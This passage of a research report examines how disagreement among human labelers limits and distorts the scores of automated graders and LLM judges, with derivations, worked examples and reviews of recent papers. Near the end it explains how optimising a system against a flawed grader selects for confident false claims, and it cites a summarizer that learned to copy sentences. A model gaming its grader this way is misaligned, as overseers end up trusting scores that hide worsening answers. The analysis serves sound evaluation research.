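*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025; "Selbstzweck" is German for "end in itself") argues for preserving variation in preference data because it reflects the range of people's values. The paper attributes fewer than 25% of disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to pure labeling error. If that figure comes from the ten-category taxonomy, it is unreliable, because the taxonomy didn't measure labeling slips. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) is more cautious and does not classify variation as signal or noise in advance.

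*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises a different objection, that developers should check whether someone has a preference before trying to preserve it. One labeler rated the same exchange three times, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot greets them back, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

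In the same paper, removing the least consistent labelers changed the majority verdict about harmfulness on 18.6% of requests. More consistent labelers also gave higher harm ratings, by an average of 13.2 points out of 100.

The abstract presents these 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the description of the experiment gives them as the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the labelers. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

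Filtering may also remove reasonable disagreement along with noise. A labeler who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency test can favor strict labelers over lenient ones. If the lenient labelers hold a different but reasonable view of harm, removing them changes whose standard the data represent. The paper leaves open whether filtering produces better reward models. Consistency checks also miss differences in interpretation when each labeler sticks to one interpretation. For example, one labeler may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

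Much of this dispute depends on whether the question has a correct answer. If two radiologists disagree about whether a woman has cancer, one of them is wrong. As the English screening data showed, their disagreement is still useful because it marks the case as uncertain. But developers should use both opinions to estimate the chance of cancer, not treat them as two valid answers.

If two people prefer chatbot answers of different lengths, there may be no mistake to correct. A majority label then records what most labelers liked and omits how many disagreed. Legal relevance falls between matters of preference and questions with a correct answer, because a dispute may have no correct answer until someone writes guidelines that settle it.

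Chew and colleagues propose a way to test whether labelers share a standard. Labelers judge one another's labels, and a model estimates how much their approval depends on the item, the people involved, and the pairing of labeler and judge. If the item matters most, a single reference label may be reasonable. If some people consistently approve of each other's labels and reject everyone else's, the data probably contain several standards. Even when labelers share a standard, the test can't show that it is correct.

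### Later facts as a check on experts

Later evidence can expose a mistake that every expert made, which measures of agreement can't do. For example, if two screening readers agree that a woman doesn't need to be called back for more tests, a later cancer diagnosis can show that both should have looked more closely.

But a later finding may answer a slightly different question from the one the experts were asked. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathologists looked for atypia in ten biopsies that local pathologists had already disagreed about. After the biopsies, doctors had removed more tissue from each woman and found no cancer or remaining atypia, and her next mammogram was normal. These results are reassuring about the women's health, but they don't prove that the original biopsies contained no atypia, because the biopsy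 may have removed all the abnormal cells.

Agreement is also low in scientific peer review. *The present and future of peer review* reports that two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript have an average correlation of only 0.34. It also notes that prominent journals and funders have rejected work that later led to Nobel Prizes. These cases show that expert reviewers can be badly wrong, but not how often, because they leave out the work that was rightly rejected.

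### Why discussion can mislead

When no later fact can show who was right, experts often settle disagreements by talking. This can correct a slip, but the experts may also agree only because one of them gives way.

Comparing separate discussions of the same item helps tell these apart. If discussion leads each group toward the correct answer, the groups should also move closer to one another. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which this didn't happen. Reviewers within a group agreed more after talking, but separate groups agreed no more than before, and often less.

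Hospital care provides a clear example. Thirteen physicians reviewed the records of 95 patients with dangerous laboratory results, judging whether medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. They then discussed their differences in pairs and rated the records again. On the reliability scale here, 1 is perfect:

| Judgment | Within a pair, before and after | Across pairs, before and after |
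|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the problem | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Even after discussion, a patient's rating depended heavily on which pair had reviewed the record. Looking only within pairs would give the false impression that discussion had made the ratings much more reliable.

Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether separate groups reach different conclusions because they follow whoever speaks first. In an experiment on 1,544 papers at a machine learning conference, they asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to start the discussion. They found no evidence that this choice affected which papers the conference accepted, so the differences between groups probably have another cause.

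Agreement and accuracy can rise together when there is a known standard to learn. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested a short training video on 75 public health professors. Those who watched it agreed more on how to score descriptions of grant proposals, and more of their scores were correct. A score was correct if it matched the rating scale's definitions, so the study shows that training can teach people to use a scale. Only the later results of the research could show whether the professors also became better at recognizing research that would succeed.

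## What an agreement rate implies about the highest score a grader can reach

Many researchers believe that an automated grader cannot match people's labels more often than people match each other's. On this view, if two experts agree on 71% of items, a grader can score at most 71%, and one that scores close to that has little room to improve.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to long research reports written by AI systems. Lv and colleagues collected 5,651 pairs of reports, and three experts with at least a master's degree independently chose the better report in each pair. On average, two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. Lv and colleagues call 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model that learns from these labels.

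Lv and colleagues' own grader uses one language model to write a list of weighted criteria for each question and another to score both reports against the list. It chose the report the experts preferred in 65.7% of new pairs. Lv and colleagues conclude that the grader has closed most of the gap to the human ceiling, and that its remaining errors come mainly from ambiguous pairs. That conclusion holds only if the ceiling is near 71.4%.

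### The best score against one label

The formulas below for a single item are standard. The range derived from them and the numbers calculated from that range are original to this report.

Suppose that an item has two possible labels, A and B, and that a share s of all labelers would choose A. Two labelers picked at random both choose A with chance s², and both choose B with chance (1 − s)², so

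agreement on the item = s² + (1 − s)²

A grader does best by always giving the more popular label. Its chance of matching one random labeler is then

best score on the item = max(s, 1 − s)

If 80% of labelers would choose A over B, two of them agree 68% of the time, but a grader that always answers A matches a labeler 80% of the time. The grader matches the first labeler more often than a second labeler does because the second labeler sometimes chooses B.

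The ceiling for a whole dataset is the average of the best scores on its items. The average agreement rate, a, does not determine this ceiling, but it does limit it:

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The ceiling equals a if labelers are unanimous on some items and split evenly on all the others. Agreement and the best score are both 100% on a unanimous item and both 50% on an evenly split one, so their averages are the same. The ceiling reaches the upper limit if labelers split in the same proportion on every item. (As agreement on an item rises, the best score rises by smaller and smaller amounts, so an uneven spread of agreement lowers the average best score.)

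The rate at which labelers agree with each other is the lowest value that a grader's maximum score can have. Two datasets with 73% agreement can have different maximums. If labelers are unanimous on 46% of items and evenly split on the other 54%, the best grader matches a labeler on all of the unanimous items and half of the others, so it scores 73%. If labelers instead split 84 to 16 on every item, the best grader scores 84%. The common claim that the maximum equals the agreement rate is correct for the first dataset but underestimates the maximum for the second by 11 points.

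| Agreement between two labelers | Best score against one label | Best score against a majority of three | Another labeler's score against that majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63–75.5% | 63–84.9% | 63–67.8% |
| 71.4% | 71.4–82.7% | 71.4–92.1% | 71.4–77.5% |
| 73% | 73–83.9% | 73–93.1% | 73–79.2% |
| 77% | 77–86.7% | 77–95.2% | 77–83.2% |

The calculation assumes that the labelers come from one population and don't influence each other's labels. It also assumes a large test set, since on 100 items a grader can score a few points above its ceiling by luck. It gives the best score possible in principle, but a real grader may lack the information needed to identify the more popular label.

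Another assumption is that the grader isn't given the labeler's identity. If it is, it can learn that person's habits, and its highest score depends on how often that person agrees with their own earlier labels. In the 1994 mammogram study, two radiologists agreed on 85% of biopsy recommendations, while one radiologist repeated their own earlier recommendation on 91%. The best score is therefore roughly 85% to 92% against a radiologist picked at random, and 91% to 95% against one whose habits the grader has learned.

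With more than two labels, agreement is still the lowest possible ceiling, but the upper limit changes. For k labels it is

(1 + √((k − 1)(ka − 1))) / k

The pathologists who sorted skin biopsies into five classes agreed with each other on 55% of readings, so the highest score a grader can reach against one pathologist's labels is between 55% and 73%.

### Scoring against a majority

Lv and colleagues scored their grader against the majority of three experts, which is easier to predict than one expert's choice. If a share p of all experts prefers the more popular report, the majority of three will prefer it with chance

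3p² − 2p³

If experts split in the same proportion on every pair, 71.4% agreement means that 82.7% of them prefer the more popular report, and a majority of three picks that report 92% of the time. If every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, using a majority vote leaves the ceiling at 71.4%, because the majority of three votes on an evenly split pair is no more predictable than a single vote. The highest score this grader can reach is therefore between 71.4% and 92%.

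Lv and colleagues' grader scored 65.7%, which is 15.7 points better than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. The best possible grader would be between 21.4 and 42.1 points better than chance, so theirs has achieved between 37% and 73% of the possible improvement. That range is too wide to show that ambiguous pairs cause most of its errors.

Comparing the grader with a fourth expert is more informative. That expert would match the majority of the other three on 71.4% to 77.5% of pairs, about 6 to 12 points more than the grader does. With about 565 pairs in the test set, the grader's score has a standard error of 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

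The 71.4% agreement rate also comes from pairs of reports close in quality, which tend to lower agreement. The researchers kept only the two best reports for each question, because a grader would have learned little from comparing a strong report with a weak one. Agreement also varied by topic, from a kappa of 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation, so a single ceiling for the whole dataset hides differences between topics.

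### Why three labels per item are too few

Someone with the experts' votes might hope to find out where in the range the ceiling lies. But three votes on a pair of reports can only be unanimous or split two to one, and the share of unanimous pairs follows directly from the agreement rate:

unanimous share = (3a − 1) / 2

An agreement rate of 71.4% implies a unanimous share of 57.1%, no matter how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. The unanimous share therefore adds no information about the ceiling beyond what the agreement rate provides. Lv and colleagues report 57.8%, and the small difference may come from how they averaged over experts.

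A fourth vote would help. Here is how often four experts would split in each way if 71.4% agreement came from the two extreme cases:

| Votes | Every pair equally divisive | Every pair unanimous or evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 47% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 41% | 29% |
| 2 to 2 | 12% | 21% |

With thousands of pairs, researchers could easily tell 12% from 21%. A result between the two would narrow the range without fixing the ceiling exactly, and more votes would narrow it further. (Three votes are slightly more informative when the labels have fixed meanings, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", because researchers can then see whether the split votes lean toward one of them.)

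*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) models the case in which every item is unanimous or evenly split. It divides items into easy ones, on which everyone agrees, and hard ones, on which everyone flips a coin. If both kinds of item have the same mix of labels, kappa estimates the share of easy items. Under this model, about 43% of the pairs of research reports are easy and 57% are hard.

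Removing disputed pairs still leaves some hard ones, because labelers who guess at random sometimes all agree. Three random guesses match a quarter of the time, so about 14% of all the report pairs would be hard pairs with unanimous votes. These would make up a quarter of the unanimous pairs. On a test made of unanimous pairs, even a predictor that got every easy pair right and guessed on the hard ones would score only 87.5%.

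Beigman Klebanov and Beigman show that having more labelers can matter more than having a high kappa. If two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900, kappa is 0.8, but with 95% confidence, as many as 13.8% of the agreed labels could be random guesses that happened to match. If five people label 1,000 items and all agree on 660, kappa is only about 0.64, but at most 5% of the agreed labels are random guesses.

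They acknowledge that the model is a simplification, since items vary in difficulty and people sometimes make careless mistakes on easy ones. They found some support for the coin flips in their work on metaphors, where labelers withdrew some of their labels four to eight weeks later.

Skipping the model and treating the votes on each item as the true shares of expert opinion overestimates the ceiling. For the research reports, this method gives a best score of 100% on the unanimous pairs and 67% on the rest, for an average of about 86%, but the ceiling against one expert can't be higher than 82.7%. This happens because three votes make opinion look more one-sided than it is, and because the method uses the same votes to choose the grader's answers and to score them.

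*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much this problem matters in GoEmotions, a collection of texts labeled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. With the emotions merged into seven classes, a widely used classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen labeler 38.8% of the time.

Inoshita calculated how much of that error no classifier could avoid. For each text, this is one minus the share of labelers who would choose the most popular emotion. Treating the observed vote shares as the true shares gave an unavoidable error of 25.8%, while a method that corrects for the small number of votes gave 39.1%. The classifier could improve by up to 13 points under the first estimate and not at all under the second.

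Across all the methods, estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. Any estimate above 100% must be too high. Inoshita's only firm conclusion is that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable.

That figure is deliberately cautious because the method behind it first removes labels that look careless, which lowers the estimate of unavoidable error. But a classifier can't predict random careless labels either, so any that remain in the test also limit its score.

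The paper also uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that converts uncertainty about a label into a minimum error rate. The inequality doesn't solve the problem of having few votes, because researchers must estimate the uncertainty from the same votes. It also gives a looser limit than the direct formula.

A grader's own score can also narrow the range. If any grader scored 80% against the majority of three experts on a large set of new report pairs, the ceiling for that comparison would be about 80% or higher, and the claimed limit of 71.4% would be wrong. A score of 65.7% does not narrow the range.

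### A check on real labels

Data from Stiennon and colleagues allow a rough test of how disagreement is spread over real items. Their labelers agreed with each other on 72% of summary pairs. On the pairs with enough labels, a single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers did so 77% of the time.

Suppose that a researcher's choice is like that of one more labeler. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, 72% agreement means that about 83% of them favor the more popular summary. The majority of three then favors it 92% of the time, and the chance that the majority matches a researcher is

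0.83 × 0.92 + 0.17 × 0.08 = 0.78

If every pair were unanimous or evenly split, the majority would match a researcher 72% of the time, no more often than a single labeler. The observed match rate is 77%, much closer to the equal-split prediction of 78%.

This does not prove that people divide in the same proportion on every pair. If people split evenly on 19% of pairs and 87 to 13 on the rest, two labelers would agree 72% of the time, and the majority would match a researcher 77% of the time. The ceiling against one label would then be about 80%, compared with 83% if the proportion were the same on every pair.

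Gooding and Mansoor report an 11-to-11 vote on one pair from the same dataset, which suggests that some pairs are more divisive than others. If 83% of people favored one summary in every pair, 22 labelers would split evenly on only about one pair in 3,500.

The 77% is also uncertain. Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and their other agreement rates with researchers have standard errors of 2 to 4 points. The pairs with enough labels may not be typical of the dataset, and researchers may judge summaries more consistently than labelers do. Still, the gain from 72% to 77% suggests that much of the disagreement came from individual labelers departing from a more popular choice, and a grader can learn to avoid such departures.

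### Programs that score above human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the common claim that human agreement limits how well a machine can perform. They and a professional search service found several papers that stated it, including some by prominent researchers, but none that cited a source. One of the six statements they quote makes the more modest claim that human agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance", which leaves open how good the program really is.

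They then looked for counterexamples and found 20 programs, described in six papers, that scored higher than the human agreement rate for the same task. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in recordings from real trials. Across the 20 programs, the median human agreement rate was 0.75 and the median program score was 0.84.

The 20 programs show that scores above human agreement are possible, but not that they are common, because the search excluded papers in which human agreement was higher than the program's score. In the wider set of programs that Boguslav and Cohen analyzed, the median score was 0.64, below the median human agreement of 0.75.

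Many of the comparisons also use different measures for the program and for people, usually F1 for the program and often kappa for human agreement. The two measures are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as when people mark phrases in a long text. But when people choose between two common labels, kappa is much lower than F1, so a program can appear to beat human agreement when it hasn't.

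To show that the 20 results were not noise, Boguslav and Cohen point out that the programs' scores rose with human agreement, with a correlation of 0.81. Part of this correlation comes from selecting only programs that scored above human agreement. When agreement is high, only a high score can exceed it, so this selection creates a correlation of about 0.5 even between random numbers. The correlation across all the programs, 0.51, is not affected by this selection.

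The lie-detection result needs a different explanation from the others. People detect lies only slightly better than chance, and they agree with each other about as often as they are right. But whether someone lied is a fact, so a program trained on who actually lied need not be limited by how often people agree.

A more recent example comes from recordings of electrical activity in the brain, which doctors classify as normal or abnormal. In 2020, researchers suggested that programs could not classify a standard set of recordings with much more than 90% accuracy, because experts in routine practice agree at about that rate. The best published accuracy was 89.8%, which seemed consistent with that limit.

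Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024), in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, then reported 99.0% on the same recordings. Earlier programs had cut each recording into short segments and given every segment the label of the whole recording. An abnormal recording can contain many normal segments, so many of these labels were wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained a second model to combine the segment results into one decision.

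This is one group's result on 276 test recordings, so it needs confirmation. If it is right, experts labeling these recordings must agree more than 90% of the time, since 90% agreement allows a score of at most 94.7% against one label. That is plausible because the recordings were chosen to suit machine learning and may be clearer than the ones doctors usually see. An agreement rate from routine practice therefore can't set the ceiling for a different set of recordings.

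Zhu and colleagues still assume that expert agreement limits the score a grader can reach. The new method reached 86.7% on a larger and more varied collection, and they describe this as close to that limit.

### When a model falls short

Simulations can show why a model exceeds human agreement, because the researchers know exactly how each label arose. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) simulated two labelers who saw one number for each item and were more likely to give a positive label when the number was higher. Each labeled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labeled the same 100 test items.

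The two labelers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, and a simple statistical model trained on their labels agreed with them at 0.35. Since the two labels were equally common, these kappas correspond to about 58% and 67.5% agreement. For 58% agreement between labelers, the formula above gives a ceiling of 58% to 70%. The exact ceiling for the simulation is a kappa of about 0.35, so the model could hardly have scored higher.

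The model succeeded because the labelers' random choices largely canceled out over 1,000 items. It learned which label was more likely for each number and gave that label every time. The two simulated labelers followed the same rule, so the experiment is equivalent to one person labeling everything, which means repeat agreement is not a ceiling on a grader's score either.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the labelers were, how much their standards differed, whether the model lacked information the labelers used, and whether the model's answers were partly random. The model's average score was higher than human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations.

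In seven of the eight exceptions, the model lacked some of the labelers' information and answered partly at random. In the eighth, it answered consistently but lacked an important piece of information, and the labelers were very consistent and shared a standard. The researchers chose the settings to produce both outcomes, so the 46 out of 54 isn't an estimate of how often real models succeed.

The model could exceed human agreement more easily when the labelers had different standards. When one labeler was strict and the other generous, the model learned a standard between the two, so it was closer to each of them than they were to each other. A high score can therefore come from a compromise that neither labeler would endorse. In the legal review with seven groups of lawyers, a program could have agreed with both the strictest and the most generous group more often than they agreed with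 each other, but this would not have shown which standard the client needed.

These conditions may explain why many graders still score below human agreement. Lv and colleagues' experts could check a report against their own knowledge of the subject, while the grader's list of criteria may leave out what they noticed. If so, better criteria could raise the grader's score even if the experts disagreed as often as before.

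### What agreement implies about accuracy

So far, the best score has meant the best match with people's labels. If each item also has a correct answer, agreement says something about how often labelers are right. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive a limit in two steps. Two labelers who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one labeler's being right never makes the other less likely to be right, they are both right at least as often as independent labelers would be. For labelers of equal accuracy, this gives

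accuracy ≤ √agreement

With 73% agreement, the labelers can be right on at most about 85% of items. They may be right far less often, because two labelers who make the same mistakes also agree. The formula behind the 85% limit is an approximation when there are only a few labelers. A more exact version, which also counts each labeler's agreement with their own label, gives a limit of 91% for three labelers.

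Xu and colleagues also show that a grader's accuracy is no lower than its score if, whenever the reference label is wrong, the grader is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. With two possible labels, this means it must be right on at least half of the items that the reference gets wrong. A grader that meets this condition and matches the reference on 90% of items is right on at least 90%.

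Together, the two results give a test for whether a grader is more accurate than the average labeler. To pass, the grader must score higher than the labelers' maximum accuracy. If labelers agree 73% of the time, it must score above 85%. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence on each side raises the requirement to about 92% on a test of 1,000 items.

If the reference is a single random label per item, no grader could pass, because the best possible score is 84%. If the reference is the majority of three labels, a grader could pass, but only if disagreement is spread fairly evenly over the items, in which case the best possible score is as high as 93%. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a grader is worse than people.

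According to Xu and colleagues, some models had passed by 2021 on two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether one sentence implies another. Their conclusion depends on each item having one correct answer. A study of 500 sentence pairs by Weber-Genzel and colleagues suggests that sentence pairs often have more than one.

The condition on wrong reference labels is harder to satisfy than it may seem. Suppose the reference is wrong on 15 of 100 items, and a grader trained on similar labels repeats 12 of those mistakes but gets everything else right. It matches the reference on 97 items but is correct on only 88. The condition fails because the grader is right on just 3 of the 15 mislabeled items.

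Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe earlier simulations by Reidsma and Carletta that show both effects. When labelers made random mistakes, a program's score tended to be lower than its accuracy. When they overused one label, its score was often higher than its accuracy, because the program had learned to overuse the same label.

### A ceiling on the score and a ceiling on accuracy

An invented example shows how far apart the agreement rate and the highest score a grader can reach can be. A test has 100 items, each with a correct answer. On each of 80 items, 90% of labelers choose the correct answer. The other 20 are misleading, and only 20% of labelers get each one right. Two labelers then agree 79% of the time.

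| Grader | Accuracy | Average score against one label |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 76% | 79% |
| Always gives the correct answer | 100% | 76% |
| Always gives the more popular answer | 80% | 88% |

The perfect grader scores lower than another labeler would because it loses points on most of the 20 misleading items. A grader that is wrong on all 20 gets the highest score. A developer who selected graders by score would therefore choose this grader, which is 80% accurate, over the perfect one.

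More labels per item would not correct this. If the reference were the majority vote of many labelers, the popular-answer grader would score nearly 100% and the perfect grader about 80%. A majority vote removes mistakes that labelers make separately but keeps the ones most of them make.

An agreement rate therefore doesn't limit how accurate a grader can be. A grader can be right more often than the people who labeled the test, especially if it also learns from biopsies, later diagnoses or other evidence that the labelers didn't have. But developers can't tell this from its score against those labels unless they know something about which mistakes the labelers share.

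When a preference comparison has no correct answer, accuracy has no meaning apart from agreement with the labelers, so the only ceiling is the highest agreement score a grader can reach. A grader that always picks the more popular answer reaches that ceiling. People who prefer the other answer will still disagree with it, and better predictions can't change that.

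## Calibrating and testing a grader on labels that experts dispute

Developers use a calibration set, which is a set of items labeled by humans, to tune an automated grader, choose between versions of it and test the one they pick. When experts dispute the labels, a developer has to work out how much of a low score is due to the grader's errors. A high score may mean that the grader is accurate or just that it makes the same mistakes as the labelers.

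### Comparing like with like

The usual check is whether the grader agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The comparison is fair only if the grader and the people are scored against the same kind of reference label, because a majority vote or an average is easier to match than one person's label.

Recent papers still mix agreement with a majority label and agreement between two experts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges for a scientific discovery benchmark with the majority label of five experts, using 135 items per judge. The kappas were 0.77 to 0.84, all within the range for pairs of experts. But the experts had the harder task, because each was compared with one other person rather than with a majority. An expert compared with the majority of the other four might well have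 scored higher than the judges.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how much this matters. Five judges and three human raters scored 1,182 AI answers in eight Indian languages. One of the scores, task quality, recorded whether an answer met requirements that a rater could check. Here is how strongly the scores for task quality correlated:

| Compared with | Judge | Human rater |
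|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| The average of two raters | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| The average of all three raters | 0.519 | – |

(The middle row converts the angles in the paper to correlations. The human in that row is the third rater, whose own score isn't part of the average.)

Someone who compared the judges' 0.519 with the raters' 0.474 would conclude that the judges had outdone the people. In both matched comparisons, the people come out ahead. Averaging explains the whole reversal. If a judge's correlation with one rater is r, and the raters' correlation with each other is h, then

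correlation with the average of k raters = r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1)h)

With r = 0.418, h = 0.474 and three raters, this gives 0.519, exactly the observed value.

The judges did worse on more subjective qualities. For how natural the language was, the correlation between a judge and a human rater was 0.207, compared with 0.357 between two human raters. The correlation between judges was 0.356, so a developer who checked only whether several judges agreed would have missed how much less they agreed with people.

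A grader sometimes agrees with the average human rating more closely than individual raters do. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots help users stay in control of their own decisions. For the comparison, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 chatbot responses, with about five ratings per response. OpenAI's o3 model, as the judge, agreed with the average human score at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.583, while each person agreed with the average of the others at only 0.320.

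The comparison is slightly uneven because the judge's reference included one more person than each crowdworker's did. By the formula above, one extra rater would raise the judge's figure by only about 5%, too little to explain the gap. A more serious limit is that the human raters were crowdworkers, and experts might be much harder to beat. When Sturgeon and colleagues inspected the disagreements, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked time or knowledge.

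### A test for replacing a labeler

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the matched comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three labelers and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one labeler.
2. On each item, check whether the grader or the left-out person matches more of the remaining labelers. A tie counts as a success for both.
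3. Calculate the grader's success rate and the person's.
4. The grader beats that person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a set margin.
5. Repeat this for every labeler. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three experts label an item A, A and B, and the grader labels it A. When the test leaves out the third expert, the grader matches both remaining experts and the third matches neither, so only the grader succeeds. When the test leaves out one of the first two, that expert and the grader each match one of the remaining two, so both succeed.

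The margin reflects the lower cost of automated labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained labelers and 20 for experts, whose time costs the most. A grader can therefore replace experts even if its success rate is well below theirs. The test is most lenient on graders that would replace experts, although the items that need experts are often those on which mistakes do the most harm.

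Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. For nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of instructions. The exception was MT-Bench, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced for comparing chatbots on open-ended questions, most of which have no reference answer.

GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label on 68% of the MT-Bench items, while two experts agreed with each other on 66%. This unmatched comparison favors GPT-4o, but in the main experiment GPT-4o beat none of the three experts, even with the 20-point margin. That doesn't prove GPT-4o was worse, because each expert had labeled only 82 items on average. A grader is also less likely to pass when the experts often disagree, because it is harder to tell who matches the others better.

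The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws several human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the grader's label, and measures how much disagreement within the group rises. By default, the grader passes if the data show that the rise is less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

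The test covered 201 combinations of 18 language models and 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of combinations with standard instructions and in 47% when each used whichever of five prompting methods worked best for it. The 47% figure is probably somewhat too high if the same items were used both to choose the method and to run the test.

Neither test measures accuracy. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for items with a fixed set of labels, a grader that always gives the majority label gets a perfect success rate, even if the majority is wrong on some items.

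### Correcting a score for mistakes in the labels

If the developer knows how often the labels are right, simple arithmetic can turn agreement into an estimate of accuracy. Suppose that each item has two possible labels, one of them correct. The grader is right with chance g, the label is right with chance q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate x is

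x = gq + (1 − g)(1 − q)

Solving for the grader's accuracy gives

g = (x + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

If the grader agrees with 70% of labels and the labels are 83.9% accurate, the grader is right on about 79.5% of items, so label errors account for almost ten percentage points of its apparent 30% error rate.

The weak spot is q, which developers usually have to estimate from agreement between labelers. Two labelers who are each right 83.9% of the time agree on 73% of items, but only if their mistakes are independent and every item is equally hard. The estimate of the grader's accuracy depends heavily on q:

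| Assumed accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of a grader that agrees with 70% of them |
|---|---|
| 80% | 83% |
| 83.9% | 79.5% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 100% | 70% |

A grader's corrected score goes up if the developer assumes the labels are less accurate, so anyone who reports a corrected score should say where the figure for label accuracy came from.

Without the assumption of independent mistakes, the range is far wider. If c is the share of items on which the grader and the label are both wrong, then

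g = x + 1 − q − 2c

With 70% agreement between the grader and the labels, and labels that are 83.9% accurate, the grader's accuracy could be anywhere from 54%, if it repeats all of the labels' mistakes, to 86%, if it repeats none of them.

### Mistakes the grader shares with the labelers

An invented test of 100 items shows how shared mistakes can defeat the correction. The labels are right on 84 items and wrong on 16:

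| Grader | Agreement with labels | Accuracy by the correction formula | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeats 8 of the labels' mistakes and makes 12 of its own | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| Copies every label | 100% | 124% | 84% |

The formula works for the grader that is always right. For the one that copies every label, it gives an impossible 124%, so the developer can at least tell that the mistakes aren't independent. The grader in the middle row is the most dangerous because its 94% is 14 points too high but looks plausible, and the developer can't detect the error from the agreement rate.

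A grader and its test labels are likely to share mistakes when the grader learned from the same kind of labels, or when a model supplied the test labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored 15 of the 54 pieces of code in the test set, and a model tuned to match their scores labeled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

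Correcting a known bias in the grader can lower its score if the labels share the bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a method for removing a judge's preference for long answers. The method helped on a dataset where the human labels didn't favor length, but hurt on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries where longer ones tended to get higher human scores. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the longer summaries were better because they covered more or the raters were too easily impressed by length.

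Adding more judges doesn't remove mistakes that they all make. For *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 language models label sentence pairs that each had 100 human labels. The models so often made mistakes on the same items that their votes were worth only about two independent ones. Measured by how closely their votes matched the spread of human opinion, the models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the task. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than four people.

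Shared mistakes matter more once developers train a system to earn high scores from the grader. Suppose that 5% of a system's answers contain a confident but false claim, and that the grader and the labelers both find such answers convincing. If the developer has the system write 20 answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of the 20 contains a false claim is

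1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If 5% of answers have a flaw and the grader always ranks an answer with that flaw first, 64% of the chosen answers will have it. Training has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common.

Fresh labels would expose the problem if only the grader accepted the false claims, since its agreement with people would drop on the new answers. If the labelers believe the claims too, agreement stays high while the answers get worse. This probably happened with the 2019 OpenAI summarizer that learned to copy whole sentences, since the workers who had trained it kept preferring its summaries.

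### How many labels a test needs

Even with perfect labels, a small test gives an imprecise score. If a grader agrees with 75% of 200 labels, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.06

Halving the interval takes four times as many items. Correcting for label mistakes widens the interval, because the formula divides by 2q − 1, where q is the accuracy of the labels. If the labels are 83.9% accurate, an interval of ±6 points becomes about ±9.

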